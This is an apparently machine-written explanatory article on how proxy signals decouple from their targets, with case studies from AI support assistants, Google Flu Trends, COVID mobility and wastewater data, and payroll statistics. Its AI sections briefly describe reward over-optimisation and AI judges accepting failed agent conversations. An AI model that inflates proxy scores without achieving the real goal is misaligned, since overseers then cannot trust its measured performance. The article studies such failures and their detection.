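# Detecting when a proxy signal stops tracking its target, from disease surveillance and economic nowcasting to deployed AI systems

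## What it means for a proxy to stop tracking its target

A proxy is a signal that people use in place of their target, the thing they care about, because the signal is faster or cheaper to measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, and governments use GDP as a proxy for welfare. Neth gives both examples in *Against Proxy Optimization* and points out that proxies stand in for their targets in different ways. Step count covers only one part of health, while other proxies cover no part of their target and only correlate with it.

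AI developers also rely on proxies. To train an assistant, they typically collect people's judgements on a sample of outputs and train a reward model to predict those judgements. They then train the assistant to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers also use AI judges, which are language models that grade another system's output against written criteria. Reward models and AI judges both replace human readers, who are slow and expensive.

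For example, a company might use an AI assistant to answer customer-support questions. After each conversation, the customer can say whether they were satisfied, and every week the company calculates the share who were. This satisfaction rating is the proxy. The target is the share of conversations in which the assistant solved the customer's problem. The chats alone don't show this, since a refund the assistant promised may never reach the customer's account. So once a month, staff check 100 conversations against the company's account records. These audits are the benchmark data, a slower measurement that the company trusts more than the rating. ("Benchmark" here does not mean a test set for comparing AI models.) For a year, the rating stays at about 80% and the audits find that about 70% of problems were solved. Then the solved share falls to 55%, while the rating stays at 80%.

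The gap is the difference between what the proxy implied and what the benchmark data later showed, here 15 points. A gap in a single month can be due to chance. Decoupling is a lasting change in the relation between proxy and target that makes the proxy misleading.

Real ratings are sparser than the example suggests. In *What sentiment analysis can't see*, Potteiger (2026) studied 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform and found that only 5.55% had customer ratings. Of those 3,911 ratings, 2,755 were fives out of five. Potteiger wanted to know how well the tone of a customer's messages predicts the rating, so tone was the proxy and the rating was the benchmark, though a rating can also be used as a proxy.

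### The relation and the ways it can fail

The simplest way to write the link is a straight line:

target = a + b × proxy + error

Here *a* sets the level, *b* is how many points the target moves when the proxy moves by one point, and the error covers everything else. Suppose past audits gave the company *a* = −10 and *b* = 1, with errors of about 2 points either way, so that a rating of 80% implies 70% solved. The table uses invented numbers to show five ways this relationship can break.

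| What changes | Rating | Solved share the old line implies | Solved share in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Level: *a* falls from −10 to −25 | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| Slope: *b* falls from 1 to 0.2 | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Noise: errors grow from 2 points to 10 | 80% | 70% | anywhere from 60% to 80% |
| Timing: the rating reacts a month late | 80% in March, 70% in April | 70%, then 60% | 60% in both months |
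| One subgroup: refund requests | 80% | 70% | 70% overall, 50% for refunds |

A failure in level is the easiest to repair. The rating still rises and falls with the solved share, so the company can subtract 15 points from the old line's estimate. A failed slope is harder to detect because the old and new lines can cross at the usual operating point (in the table, *a* rises to 54 so that they do). An audit at a rating of 80% then shows no gap. The gap appears when someone changes the assistant and the rating moves, which is when the company wants to know whether the change helped.

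Extra noise leaves the average gap at zero over many months but makes any single week's rating nearly useless. A late proxy produces a gap that closes by itself. In the subgroup row, the average solved share is still 70%, but it has risen to 75% for billing, which accounts for 80% of conversations, and dropped to 50% for refunds, which account for the other 20%.

*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) used 80 simulated A/B tests (experiments that give two versions of a product to randomly chosen users) to look for proxies that point the wrong way in particular groups of users. The best early signals moved in the opposite direction to the overall long-term effect in 13% of group-level comparisons in advertising data and 68% in video-recommendation data. Launch decisions based on the overall proxy agreed with the long-term outcome 98.4% of the time on average, but always launching would have scored the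 same, because these signals favoured launching in every test. The 68% figure may overstate how often the proxies failed. Amudala compared each group's proxy with the long-term effect on all users, so a proxy that correctly showed harm to one group would count as wrong if the overall effect was positive.

### Why nobody notices

The rating stays at 80% in the level, noise and subgroup rows. In the slope row it rises, which a manager would take as good news. The rating's history does not include the values of *a* and *b*, so an alarm that uses only that history cannot respond when they change.

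In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) altered the recorded outcomes in a dataset of 1.37 million loans, left the borrowers' details unchanged, and applied four monitors: one for the credit model's scores, one for its inputs and two for its confidence. None of the four measurements changed at all in any period. This was almost certain because the monitors do not use outcomes, and Solozobov treats the result as a check on the logic. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a similar result for models that rank shares: when only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, no summary of predicted errors detects the change better than chance. Solozobov puts the wait for outcomes at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit.

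The closest evidence for customer support comes from *GAUGE*, a study by Amazon researchers Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026). They had AI agents handle retail and airline requests from simulated customers, and measured success mainly by whether the right changes appeared in the database. They then deliberately impaired one agent, for instance by limiting the number of steps it could take. Its success rate fell from 0.66 to 0.05, but satisfaction scores barely changed. Three people also rated 150 transcripts without knowing the outcomes. Of the conversations they rated satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample.

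In terms of the line, *b* was roughly zero. Strictly speaking this is not decoupling, because satisfaction did not track success in that sample to begin with. The raters were also reading about someone else's refund, and a real customer who did not get the money may be less forgiving. The accuracy of a grader's acceptances also depended on what it could read. In that larger set, 40.2% of all conversations had failed. Among the conversations an AI judge accepted, 32.7% had failed when it could read only the conversation, and 20.0% when it could also read the agent's actions and the customer's goal.

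A proxy can move and still track its target. If harder questions arrive, the rating may fall to 70% and the solved share to 60% while the relationship between them stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, or virtual drift. The distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the distribution of outcomes for given inputs, P(Y|X), does not. Concept drift, or real drift, is a change in P(Y|X). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts what students know, uses these definitions and adds label shift, in which the mix of outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs for each outcome does not.

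Real and virtual drift call for different responses. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) found that, in simulated data streams, retraining a model after real drift raised its accuracy by up to 25.8 percentage points, while retraining after purely virtual drift used 2,000 labelled examples and raised accuracy by 0.2 points.

### Four causes

A proxy can stop tracking its target when the measuring instrument changes or conditions move outside the range in which it works. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) mentions wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. The support company would change its instrument if it moved its survey from an email the following week to a pop-up at the end of the chat, before customers know whether their refund has arrived. If an AI judge supplies the rating, switching to a new version of the judge also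 changes the instrument.

The world or the population can change while the instrument stays the same. In the earlier subgroup example, 75% of billing conversations and 50% of refund conversations were solved, and both groups gave a rating of 80%. If refunds grow from 20% to 60% of conversations, the overall solved share drops from 70% to 60% and the rating does not move. The relation between the rating and the solved share still holds within each group but not in the totals, so whether this counts as a change in the inputs or in the relation depends on what the company records. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from web searches, was vulnerable to this kind of change because people's reasons for searching can change.

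A third possibility is that the proxy and target have different definitions, or that somebody redefines one of them. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) separates satisfaction with the agent from satisfaction with the outcome. The outcome score depends on whether the agent resolved the problem, regardless of whether the agent was warm or curt. A single overall rating mixes the two kinds of satisfaction in proportions that nobody controls. The definition of the target can also change. If the company starts counting a problem as solved whenever the customer does not write back within a week, the share of problems counted as solved may jump without any improvement in the assistant.

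Finally, a proxy can stop tracking its target because people or systems act on the proxy, which is known as Goodhart's law. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer inflation through the money stock, and each tended to pick the measure of money with the most stable past relation to national income. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that many of these relations had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a throwaway line and based it on limited evidence. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern,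 and there "target" means a number that somebody has to hit, rather than the quantity a proxy is meant to track.

In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank of England paper, Hacche fitted an equation for M3, a broad measure of money, to data from 1963 to 1971 and used it to predict the next ten quarters. If the relation had held, about 95% of outcomes should have fallen within two standard errors of the prediction. M3 grew faster than predicted in nine of the ten quarters, and by more than two standard errors in eight of them. Hacche acknowledged that the equation might have been faulty from the start, but thought a structural change was more likely, because reforms in 1971 had led banks to compete for large deposits. The episode therefore at least partly reflects a change in the banking system, which makes it a less clean example of Goodhart's law than its fame suggests.

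*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models what happens when a statistician publishes a linear scoring formula, with intercept *a* and slope *b*, and people inflate their inputs to raise their scores. Inflating an input by *m* raises the score by *b* × *m*. If doing so costs (*c*/2) × *m*², the best choice is *m* = *b*/*c*, whatever the true value of the input. Everyone therefore inflates by the same amount, every prediction is too high by *b*²/*c*, and the statistician can correct the formula by lowering *a* by that much. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, a support team that pleads for good marks would add 10 points to its rating, so 80% would mean what 70% used to. If the cost depends instead on the percentage by which people inflate, larger values are inflated by more, and the statistician has to lower the slope. Both corrections require knowing how much gaming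 costs.

The link can fail without anyone cheating. Of the four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, only the adversarial one needs another party with its own goals. The regressional mechanism arises because ratings are partly noise, so a company that picks the best-rated of fifty versions of its assistant also picks a lucky one. A line fitted to comparable versions already allows for that luck through *b*, but people who read the rating as the solved share will be misled. The extremal mechanism applies when the company pushes the rating up to 98%, where it has never run an audit and nobody has checked the line. The causal mechanism applies when the company hands out vouchers, which breaks the link because vouchers raise the rating without solving anything. The damage depends on optimisation pressure, the force with which training or selection pushes a system to score higher on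 the proxy. Training against a reward model can apply a great deal of this pressure, and researchers call the result reward over-optimisation.

### False alarms, power and delay

Benchmark data are usually a sample, so they vary by chance. Suppose the support company raises an alarm whenever 60 or fewer of the month's 100 audited conversations were solved. If the true share is still 70%, chance alone will set off the alarm in about 2% of months, which is the false-alarm rate for a single check. Over twelve monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than 20%.

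Power is the chance that the alarm goes off when a decoupling has occurred. At each audit, it is about 87% after a fall to 55%, but only about 17% after a fall to 65%. Detection delay is the time between the start of a decoupling and the alarm, and it would average nearly six months for the fall to 65%. The company could lower the threshold to 55 solved conversations, which would cut false alarms to around one month in a thousand, but it would then take more than three years, on average, to detect the fall to 65%.

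Oda found the same trade-off with Page–Hinkley, a standard detector that watches a model's running errors. At its default setting, it gave false alarms in 13% of runs and missed 5% of real changes. When Oda tightened it enough to eliminate false alarms on unchanged data, it missed every case of one of the benchmark's two kinds of real change. Oda used simulated streams and was comparing the detector with a new method of his own. His method was slower when true outcomes arrived late. It found a real change after 1,300 samples when outcomes arrived at once, after 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 samples late, and after 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 samples late. If the support company's auditors take an extra month to report, every detection comes a month later.

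## How disease surveillance checks fast signals against clinical records

Laboratory tests take days to confirm an infection, and many sick people never take one, so health agencies also count symptoms, which epidemiologists call syndromic surveillance. In the United States, a network of clinics and doctors' practices sends the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) a weekly report of the share of visits for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. These figures arrive one to two weeks late, while New York City's emergency departments supply a similar count within about a day. CDC sorts the share of emergency visits for acute respiratory illness into five levels, from very low to very high, on its current *Illness Levels Over Time* page.

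The target is influenza illness in the population. Clinic visits for fever and cough are an imperfect measure of it, since other viruses cause the same symptoms and many people with influenza stay at home. But clinics record every patient who visits, so epidemiologists use visits as a benchmark for faster or cheaper signals such as web searches.

### Alarms for outbreaks

The oldest of the usual alarm methods comes from Robert Serfling, a CDC statistician who published it in 1963. It predicts what the share of visits would be in week *t* without an epidemic:

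expected share = c₀ + c₁ × t + c₂ × sin(2πt/52) + c₃ × cos(2πt/52)

The c₁ term allows for a slow trend, and the sine and cosine terms together model a yearly cycle. The epidemiologist fits the curve to weeks without an epidemic and sets a threshold above it, often at 1.96 standard deviations. If the expected share for a week in January is 2% and the standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points, the threshold is about 2.6%. Epidemiologists attribute the excess, the part of the observed share above the curve, to influenza.

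A CUSUM chart adds up deviations from an expected value and raises an alarm when the running total passes a limit, so it can catch a small rise that lasts for weeks. *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy* uses separate CUSUM charts for positive COVID-19 cases and for virus in sewage. The chart for cases crossed its upper limit on January 19, 2022. Farrington-type regression, which British statisticians developed in the 1990s, predicts this week's count from counts at the same time of year in earlier years. It gives less weight to weeks with past outbreaks and flags any count above an upper prediction limit. Agencies can run it automatically on hundreds of diseases.

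All of these methods compare a signal with its own history. They are designed to detect outbreaks and do not test whether the signal still tracks illness. A jump in searches for "flu symptoms" triggers an alert whether the people searching are ill or have just seen a news report about flu.

In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) applied Serfling thresholds separately to the CDC visit data and to Google Flu Trends, which estimated the same share of visits from web searches. In the 2012/13 season, the search-based estimate crossed its threshold eight weeks before the visit data crossed theirs. In the spring of 2009, during the first wave of an influenza pandemic, the national search-based estimate never stayed above its threshold for two weeks in a row, so it would not have triggered an outbreak alarm.

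### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008. Its estimates came out about a day after each week ended, well ahead of CDC's reports. To build the model, engineers compared the weekly frequency of each of the 50 million most common US search queries with CDC's visit data from 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best.

With so many candidate queries and only 1,152 data points on visits, some queries would match by luck. If an unrelated query had a one-in-a-million chance of matching well enough, about 50 would still get through. Queries could also match because they were seasonal. Searches about high school basketball rise in winter, as influenza does, and the engineers had to remove them by hand. Outsiders could not check the remaining queries because Google never published the list.

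Flu Trends' first serious failure came within months. In late April 2009, a new influenza virus, A/H1N1, caused an outbreak in Queens, New York, and visits for influenza-like illness soon rose sharply across much of the country. They peaked that spring at 2.7% of all visits nationally, while Flu Trends' estimate peaked at 1.5%. In New York City, they reached 14.3% of emergency visits, while Flu Trends' estimate for New York State reached 1.4%. Olson and colleagues added up the weekly excess over the whole wave and found 10.3 percentage points in the national visit data and 0.3 in Flu Trends.

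Google revised the model that autumn, using visit data from the first 20 weeks of the pandemic and loosening the criteria for including a query. It also replaced the published history with estimates from the new model. These capture 94% of the national excess in the spring of 2009, compared with 3% for the live estimates.

The revised model did well at first, then began to overestimate flu levels. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that its estimates exceeded the CDC's figure in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 21, 2011 to September 1, 2013. In the first week of 2012, its estimate was 64.7% too high. The following winter was moderately severe, but Flu Trends' estimates made it look by far the worst in more than a decade.

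The overestimates drew wide attention only in early 2013, about a year and a half after they began. The benchmark data had been available throughout, at most two weeks late. Anyone counting how often the estimates were too high or too low would have noticed the problem during the first winter, because even if all eight exceptions had fallen in the first 30 weeks, the other 22 estimates would have been too high.

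### Why correlation missed the doubling

The table gives the national figures from Olson and colleagues. R² is the squared correlation between the weekly estimates and the visit data, which equals the share of the variation in one series that a linear fit to the other accounts for. The excess ratio is Flu Trends' total excess divided by the total excess in the visit data, so a value of 1 means the totals agree.

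| Period | Model | R² | Peak in visit data | Peak in Flu Trends | Excess ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Original | 0.91 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.03 |
| Autumn 2009 | Revised | 0.98 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 0.74 |
| 2012/13 season | Revised | 0.90 | 6.1% | 10.6% | 2.68 |

Flu Trends had about the same R² when it missed a pandemic wave as when it overstated an epidemic by a factor of 2.68. Correlations had already misled a team from Google and CDC into concluding that the original model "performed well prior to and during" the 2009 pandemic.

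A small example shows why. Suppose the excess in the visit data over five weeks is 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1 points, and a proxy reads exactly double: 2, 4, 8, 4 and 2. Correlation uses only each week's distance from its own series' average. For the visit data, with an average of 2, the distances are −1, 0, 2, 0 and −1. For the proxy, with an average of 4, they are −2, 0, 4, 0 and −2. Multiplying the two lists week by week and adding up gives 12. The squared distances add up to 6 for the visit data and 24 for the proxy. Hence:

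correlation = 12 / √(6 × 24) = 12 / 12 = 1

slope = 12 / 6 = 2

The doubling cancels out of the correlation because it appears in both the top and the bottom of the formula. It remains in the slope, which is how far the proxy moves when the visit data move by one point, because the slope formula divides only by the spread of the visit data. The next table applies the same calculation to other faults.

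| Fault | Proxy's five readings | Correlation | Slope | Excess ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 4, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Reads double | 2, 4, 8, 4, 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Reads one tenth | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reads one point too high | 2, 3, 5, 3, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Reads double, plus one point | 3, 5, 9, 5, 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

Correlation is perfect in every row. The slope changes when the scale changes but is unaffected by a constant error. The excess ratio changes in both cases, so identifying the fault requires both measures.

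For the 2012/13 season, Olson and colleagues found a national slope of 1.91, whereas an accurate estimate would have a slope of 1. (This slope predicts the proxy from the benchmark data. The line in the previous section predicts the benchmark from the proxy, so its *b* would have fallen from 1 to about a half.) The excess ratio was higher, at 2.68. When both figures cover the same weeks, the ratio equals the slope plus the constant error divided by the average excess. The difference therefore suggests that Flu Trends was too high by a fixed amount as well as too sensitive, which fits with its crossing the epidemic threshold eight weeks early. In the 2009 wave, the slope was 0.11 for the region around New York and 0.05 for the city. The estimates rose and fell at roughly the right times, but by far too little.

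A correlation calculated over several seasons falls when the slope changes between them, because no single line fits all the seasons. The revised model's national R² was at least 0.88 in each season from 2009/10 to 2012/13, but 0.73 over the whole period of live use. It had been 0.94 while Google was fitting the model. A drop like this is a reason to look further, though it does not show when the relation changed or in which direction.

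The excess ratio can mislead too, because errors in different weeks can cancel out. In New York City in the autumn of 2009, the ratio was 0.92, close to the ideal of 1, yet Flu Trends estimates peaked three weeks before emergency department visits did. Olson and colleagues recommend comparing the start, peak and total size of each epidemic. They also point out weaknesses in the clinical data they use as ground truth. For example, worried people visit doctors more often during a scare, which can change the share of visits for flu-like illness even when infections don't change.

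### What went wrong, and how sure anyone can be

The best explanation for the 2009 miss is that the engineers had fitted the model to four ordinary winter flu seasons, whereas the pandemic began in spring and mostly affected younger people. A model that relied partly on searches tied to winter would fail in this way. The Google and CDC team blamed changes in how people searched during an unusual outbreak. Both explanations could be true, but nobody outside Google could separate the two effects because the queries were secret.

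Google's engineers blamed the overestimates of 2012/13 on news coverage, which they thought had led healthy people to search for influenza. Many journalists adopted this explanation, but Lazer and colleagues call the evidence for it tenuous. The bird flu scare of 2005/06 and the 2009 pandemic also got heavy coverage, and the revised model performed relatively well for both periods. The engineers' chart of news volume appears to begin only in 2010, so it leaves both out. News coverage in 2012/13 also cannot explain why the estimates were already more than 60% too high a year earlier. The engineers had measured the error in percentage points, which is small whenever influenza is rare, so the earlier winter's estimates looked more accurate than they were.

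Lazer and colleagues suspect changes to Google's own search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Someone who searched for "fever" might now click through to a search about influenza, which would raise the count without anyone else falling ill. The long run of overestimates started two months after the first announcement. Searches for influenza treatments, and for how to tell influenza from a cold, also rose and fell with Flu Trends' errors. In the previous section's terms, the measuring instrument had changed. The evidence is circumstantial, because nobody switched the suggestions off for some users and compared their searches with everyone else's. Nothing suggests that anyone manipulated the searches on purpose.

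In 2013, Google's engineers acted on their own theory by damping spikes that coincided with news coverage and changing the statistical method used to combine the queries. In the following season, Flu Trends was still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and its peak was about 30% above CDC's. This was an improvement, but the new model's estimates were about 12% lower than the old model's in the six weeks for which Lazer and colleagues had both, so the engineers may simply have lowered the estimates overall. One season of data, with both changes made at once, was not enough to tell whether their theory was correct.

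### Predictable errors and recalibration

If an estimate makes full use of the available information, last week's error doesn't help predict this week's. Lazer and colleagues found that Flu Trends failed this test because its errors were autocorrelated, meaning that one overestimate tended to follow another. The size and direction of the errors also varied with the time of year. After the 2013 update, the autocorrelation was still detectable within 30 weeks, nationally and in nine of the ten regions they examined.

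Before the 2013 update, Flu Trends missed CDC's figure by an average of 0.486 percentage points in either direction. A model that used only the time of year and visit data at least two weeks old did better, missing by 0.311 points. Combining the two reduced the average miss to 0.232 points, a quarter less than the model using old visit data had achieved without Flu Trends. The searches therefore contained useful information even when their level was badly wrong.

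Lazer and colleagues give the formula for the combined model. Here *flu* is CDC's figure, *G* is Flu Trends' estimate, and *t* − 2 means two weeks earlier:

flu(t) = α + β₁G(t) + β₂flu(t−2) + β₃[G(t−2) − flu(t−2)] + β₄[G(t−3) − flu(t−3)] + an effect for the week of the year

The brackets contain the most recent known gaps. If Flu Trends has lately been too high, the brackets are positive, and negative values of β₃ and β₄ pull the new estimate down. In the 2013/14 season, this model reduced the average miss from 0.211 to 0.085 points. The thirty national observations were too few to rule out luck, but the improvement across the regions was statistically significant.

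Correcting a proxy with lagged benchmark data in this way is called recalibration. It works best when the error is steady. Suppose a short scare makes Flu Trends run 3 points too high for four weeks, and the agency always subtracts the gap from two weeks earlier. The corrected estimate is still 3 points too high for the first two weeks, then right for the next two. For the two weeks after that, it is 3 points too low, because the agency is still subtracting the earlier error after Flu Trends has returned to normal.

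Recalibration can hide a steady fault in the raw signal. After two weeks the corrected estimate is accurate again, so anyone who watches only that estimate will see no problem, even though the raw signal may need a correction of 3 points this year and 5 the next. If the visit data then arrive late or stop, the agency must rely on a proxy whose faults it has never had to notice. Any error in the visit data also carries over into the corrected estimate. An agency that recalibrates should therefore record the gap between the raw signal and the visit data, and base its alerts on that gap.

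Such a record can easily disappear, as when Google rewrote its past estimates. When Lazer and colleagues tried to reconstruct the old estimates, they found that a file labelled as the 2009 model's results for earlier years held the 2008 model's instead. They could confirm this only because the Internet Archive had saved an older version of the website.

### Phone mobility and COVID-19

In the spring of 2020, governments ordered people to stay at home, and phone data showed within days how far they had complied. Mobility became a popular proxy for contacts between people, and through them for the spread of the virus. Researchers looking for a decoupling had an advantage here. They knew roughly when the relation was likely to change, namely when governments relaxed the restrictions, so they could compare the periods before and after. (Formal break tests can also search for an unknown date.)

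*Reduction in mobility and COVID-19 transmission* compared mobility with transmission in 52 countries. In 73% of them, transmission fell significantly with the initial drop in mobility. After governments eased strict measures, the study found evidence that the two had decoupled in 80% of countries. Where the relationship changed, mobility explained a median of 74% of the variation in transmission before the easing and 30% after it.

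The drop from 74% to 30% is weaker evidence of decoupling than it looks, because R² depends on how much the proxy varies as well as on how closely the target follows it. Lockdowns caused enormous swings in mobility. If the later swings were a little over a third as large, R² would fall from 75% to about 29% even if the line and the errors around it stayed the same. Better evidence is that, in countries where the relation was clear in both periods, the same level of mobility went with less transmission after the easing than before. The researchers credit continued social distancing, which phone data do not capture. A forecaster using the spring relation would therefore have predicted too much transmission.

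*Correlations of mobility and Covid-19 transmission in global data* (Bergman and Fishman, 2023) covers 99 countries from March to December 2020. On average, a 10-percentage-point fall in mobility went with a fall of 0.05 to 0.07 in the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. The link was strong in most regions in spring and weakened over the summer, especially in Europe and Asia. It was also weaker where governments required face coverings, as one would expect if masks made each contact less risky.

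Within the United States, the link between mobility and infections also varied from place to place. *The changing relationship between cell phone mobility and COVID-19*, a 2021 paper by Jewell, Futoma, Hannah and colleagues, modelled weekly growth in infections across 94% of US counties. The team divided the year from February 2020 into four 13-week waves and let the effect of mobility differ between waves and between metropolitan areas. The effect was strong in New York in the first two waves and in Green Bay, Wisconsin, in the last three. The model fitted best in April and May 2020. The team concluded that mobility was not a reliable predictor of county infection rates, but warned that access to tests had changed during the year, so some of the apparent decoupling may have come from the case counts.

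Kostandova, Schluth and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review of using population-level human mobility data*, examined 232 papers from the period up to May 2021. About 90% did not report checking the mobility data for accuracy, either internally or against another source. About 80% did not test whether their analysis needed mobility data, and only seven papers compared predictions made with and without the data, the kind of comparison that Flu Trends failed. The nine US papers that related mobility to the reproduction number showed no consistent relationship, but they defined and modelled both quantities in different ways.

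### Wastewater, where either side can drift

People infected with the COVID-19 virus shed it into the sewers whether or not they take a test, and many health agencies now rely on wastewater to track the disease. Mustapha, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Association between SARS-CoV-2 in wastewater and COVID-19 hospitalizations*, compared national wastewater levels with hospital admissions in Denmark, the Netherlands and the United States. In the United States, the correlation was 0.89 overall and at least 0.91 in each period when a single variant was dominant.

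They also divided weekly admissions per million people by the wastewater level, which they scaled so that each country's highest reading was 1. The median US ratio was 393 when the BA.1 variant dominated in early 2022. It fell with each new dominant variant, to 369, 293, 239 and then 167 under JN.1. A hospital planner who applied the BA.1 ratio to JN.1 wastewater would have expected 2.4 times as many admissions as occurred. That error is almost as large as Flu Trends' in 2012/13, and here too the correlation does not reveal it.

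Denmark and the Netherlands showed no clear trend in these ratios. But when the researchers added the date to a regression of admissions on the amount of virus in the previous week's wastewater, they found that admissions for the same amount of virus fell significantly in all three countries, by roughly 30% a year in Denmark and the United States and 20% in the Netherlands. Including the date reduced the average US prediction error from 27% to 11%, although this was a fit to past data and not a live forecast.

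Whether wastewater failed as a proxy depends on the target. If immunity has made infections milder, the same amount of virus still indicates a similar number of infections, but fewer of them end in hospital. An agency could then keep using the old relation to estimate infections, but not to plan hospital beds. Mustapha and colleagues think growing immunity from vaccination and infection is the likely reason for the change, along with better early treatment or less virulent variants. Most of them work for Pfizer, which sells a COVID-19 vaccine. They also mention changes in the measurement itself. Denmark, for example, went from 202 sampling sites in April 2022 to 29 two years later.

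Sometimes the benchmark drifts rather than the fast signal. *When Testing Went Quiet, the Sewers Kept Talking* (Javanmardi, Neusser and colleagues, 2026) tracks virus levels in Munich's wastewater from April 2020 to April 2025. The amount of virus per reported case stayed near its baseline while testing was mandatory and rose markedly after the mandate ended in March 2023. The researchers conclude that case counts were missing more and more infections. A monitor that used those counts as its benchmark would instead have indicated that wastewater was overstating infections. The researchers' laboratory changed its methods in September and November 2022, which could also have shifted the ratio, but the timing of the rise fits the end of mandatory testing better.

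Haraguchi, Klaassen and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Relationship Between Wastewater Data and Case Notifications for COVID-19 Surveillance*, found a similar drift in 107 US counties between July 2020 and March 2023. Their model of reported cases allows for it explicitly:

log(expected cases per person) = αₜ + county level + county slope × wastewater level

The term αₜ is the same for every county but can change from week to week. The model's predictions had a median correlation of 0.904 with reported cases, but because αₜ continually corrects the fit, this correlation does not establish whether the relation between virus levels and reported cases held steady. After early 2022, αₜ fell steadily, meaning that the same amount of virus went with fewer and fewer reported cases. The researchers attribute this mainly to less testing and reporting. They publish αₜ alongside the predictions,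 so readers can see how large the correction has become.

A ratio of two series cannot show which of them changed, so a third series helps. In France, according to *Wastewater-Based Epidemiological Surveillance in France*, wastewater and reported COVID-19 cases began to diverge towards the end of 2022, while wastewater and emergency visits for COVID-19 continued to rise and fall together. This suggests that the divergence came from the case counts. Even so, the ratio of wastewater to emergency visits varied from wave to wave, so neither series was a fixed reference. Liabeuf, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2*, compared five and a half years of samples from Montpellier with 15 health indicators. During the pandemic, wastewater led hospital admissions by 8 to 12 days, but both the lead and the strength of the correlations changed with the variant,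 the wave and the vaccination rate.

CDC regularly recalibrates its wastewater index. The index, described in CDC's *Using the Wastewater Viral Activity Level* (2026), measures how many standard deviations the current amount of virus at a site is above a baseline. The baseline is a typical low level, set at the 10th percentile of readings from the past 24 months. CDC recalculates it twice a year for COVID-19 and reviews the method and the cut-offs between "low", "moderate" and "high" every summer. Each time, it recomputes all past values, which keeps the series comparable but means the current file does not show what officials saw at the time. According to CDC's *State/Territory Wastewater Data for Respiratory Viruses*, the cut-off for "high" COVID-19 levels rose from 5.3 to 7.9 in August 2026. Because CDC also changed the index values, it may not take more virus to reach "high" than before.

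A revision the year before had already drawn criticism. The Sick Times is a small outlet that reports on COVID-19 and is critical of CDC. Its *National COVID-19 trends, August 19* (2025) noted that the national index had risen 55% in a week while CDC, which had just raised its cut-offs, classed activity as "low". Both can be true, because a low level can rise fast. The outlet's stronger objection is that the index compares today's virus with a baseline that already includes constant transmission. Suppose the amount of virus at a site doubles and stays doubled for two years. Because CDC works with logarithms, doubling adds the same amount to every reading and, eventually, to the baseline. The index depends on the difference between them, so it returns to its earlier value even though the water contains twice as much virus. CDC also compares its categories with emergency-visit data each year,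 which could reveal such a rise if the extra infections sent more people to hospital.

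## How payroll statistics are corrected with tax records

Every year, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) checks its monthly jobs estimates against tax records. Nobody was responsible for checking Google Flu Trends against clinic visits on a fixed date, although anyone could have done so. The BLS target is the number of nonfarm payroll jobs. The proxy is a monthly estimate based mainly on a survey of employers, and the benchmark is a nearly complete count from unemployment-insurance tax records. In February 2026, BLS announced that its estimate for March 2025 had been 862,000 jobs too high.

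### The monthly estimate

According to the *CES Net Birth-Death Model* page of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the payroll survey covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies with 622,000 worksites, which together employ about a quarter of all payroll workers. Each month, BLS asks them how many people were on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th. It calculates the employment growth rate at worksites that reported both this month and last month, then applies that rate to the previous month's estimated total. It revises the figure in each of the next two months as late replies arrive.

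Suppose BLS estimated last month that an industry had 1,000,000 jobs, and employment at the reporting worksites has since risen by 0.2%. The new estimate is 1,002,000. If true growth was 0.15%, the estimate is 500 jobs too high. Next month's estimate starts from this total, so the errors accumulate. After a year of the same monthly error, the estimate is about 6,000 jobs too high, or 0.6%. An average error of less than 0.05 percentage points a month was therefore enough to produce the 0.54% gap in March 2025.

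The survey also misses new businesses, which cannot enter the sample until they are at least a year old. When a business stops replying, BLS often cannot tell whether it has closed. To deal with both problems, BLS first leaves businesses that did not reply out of the growth calculation, which amounts to assuming that their employment grew at the same rate as everyone else's. Jobs at closed businesses therefore stay in the estimate and make up for the missing jobs at new ones. New businesses usually create more jobs than this step allows for, so BLS then adds a forecast of the remainder from its "birth-death model", which it fits to about five years of tax records.

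Decker (2026), in *Measuring Payroll Employment*, calculates that the forecast accounted for more than 70% of the private-sector job gains that BLS reported for the year to March 2025.

### Re-anchoring the estimate each March

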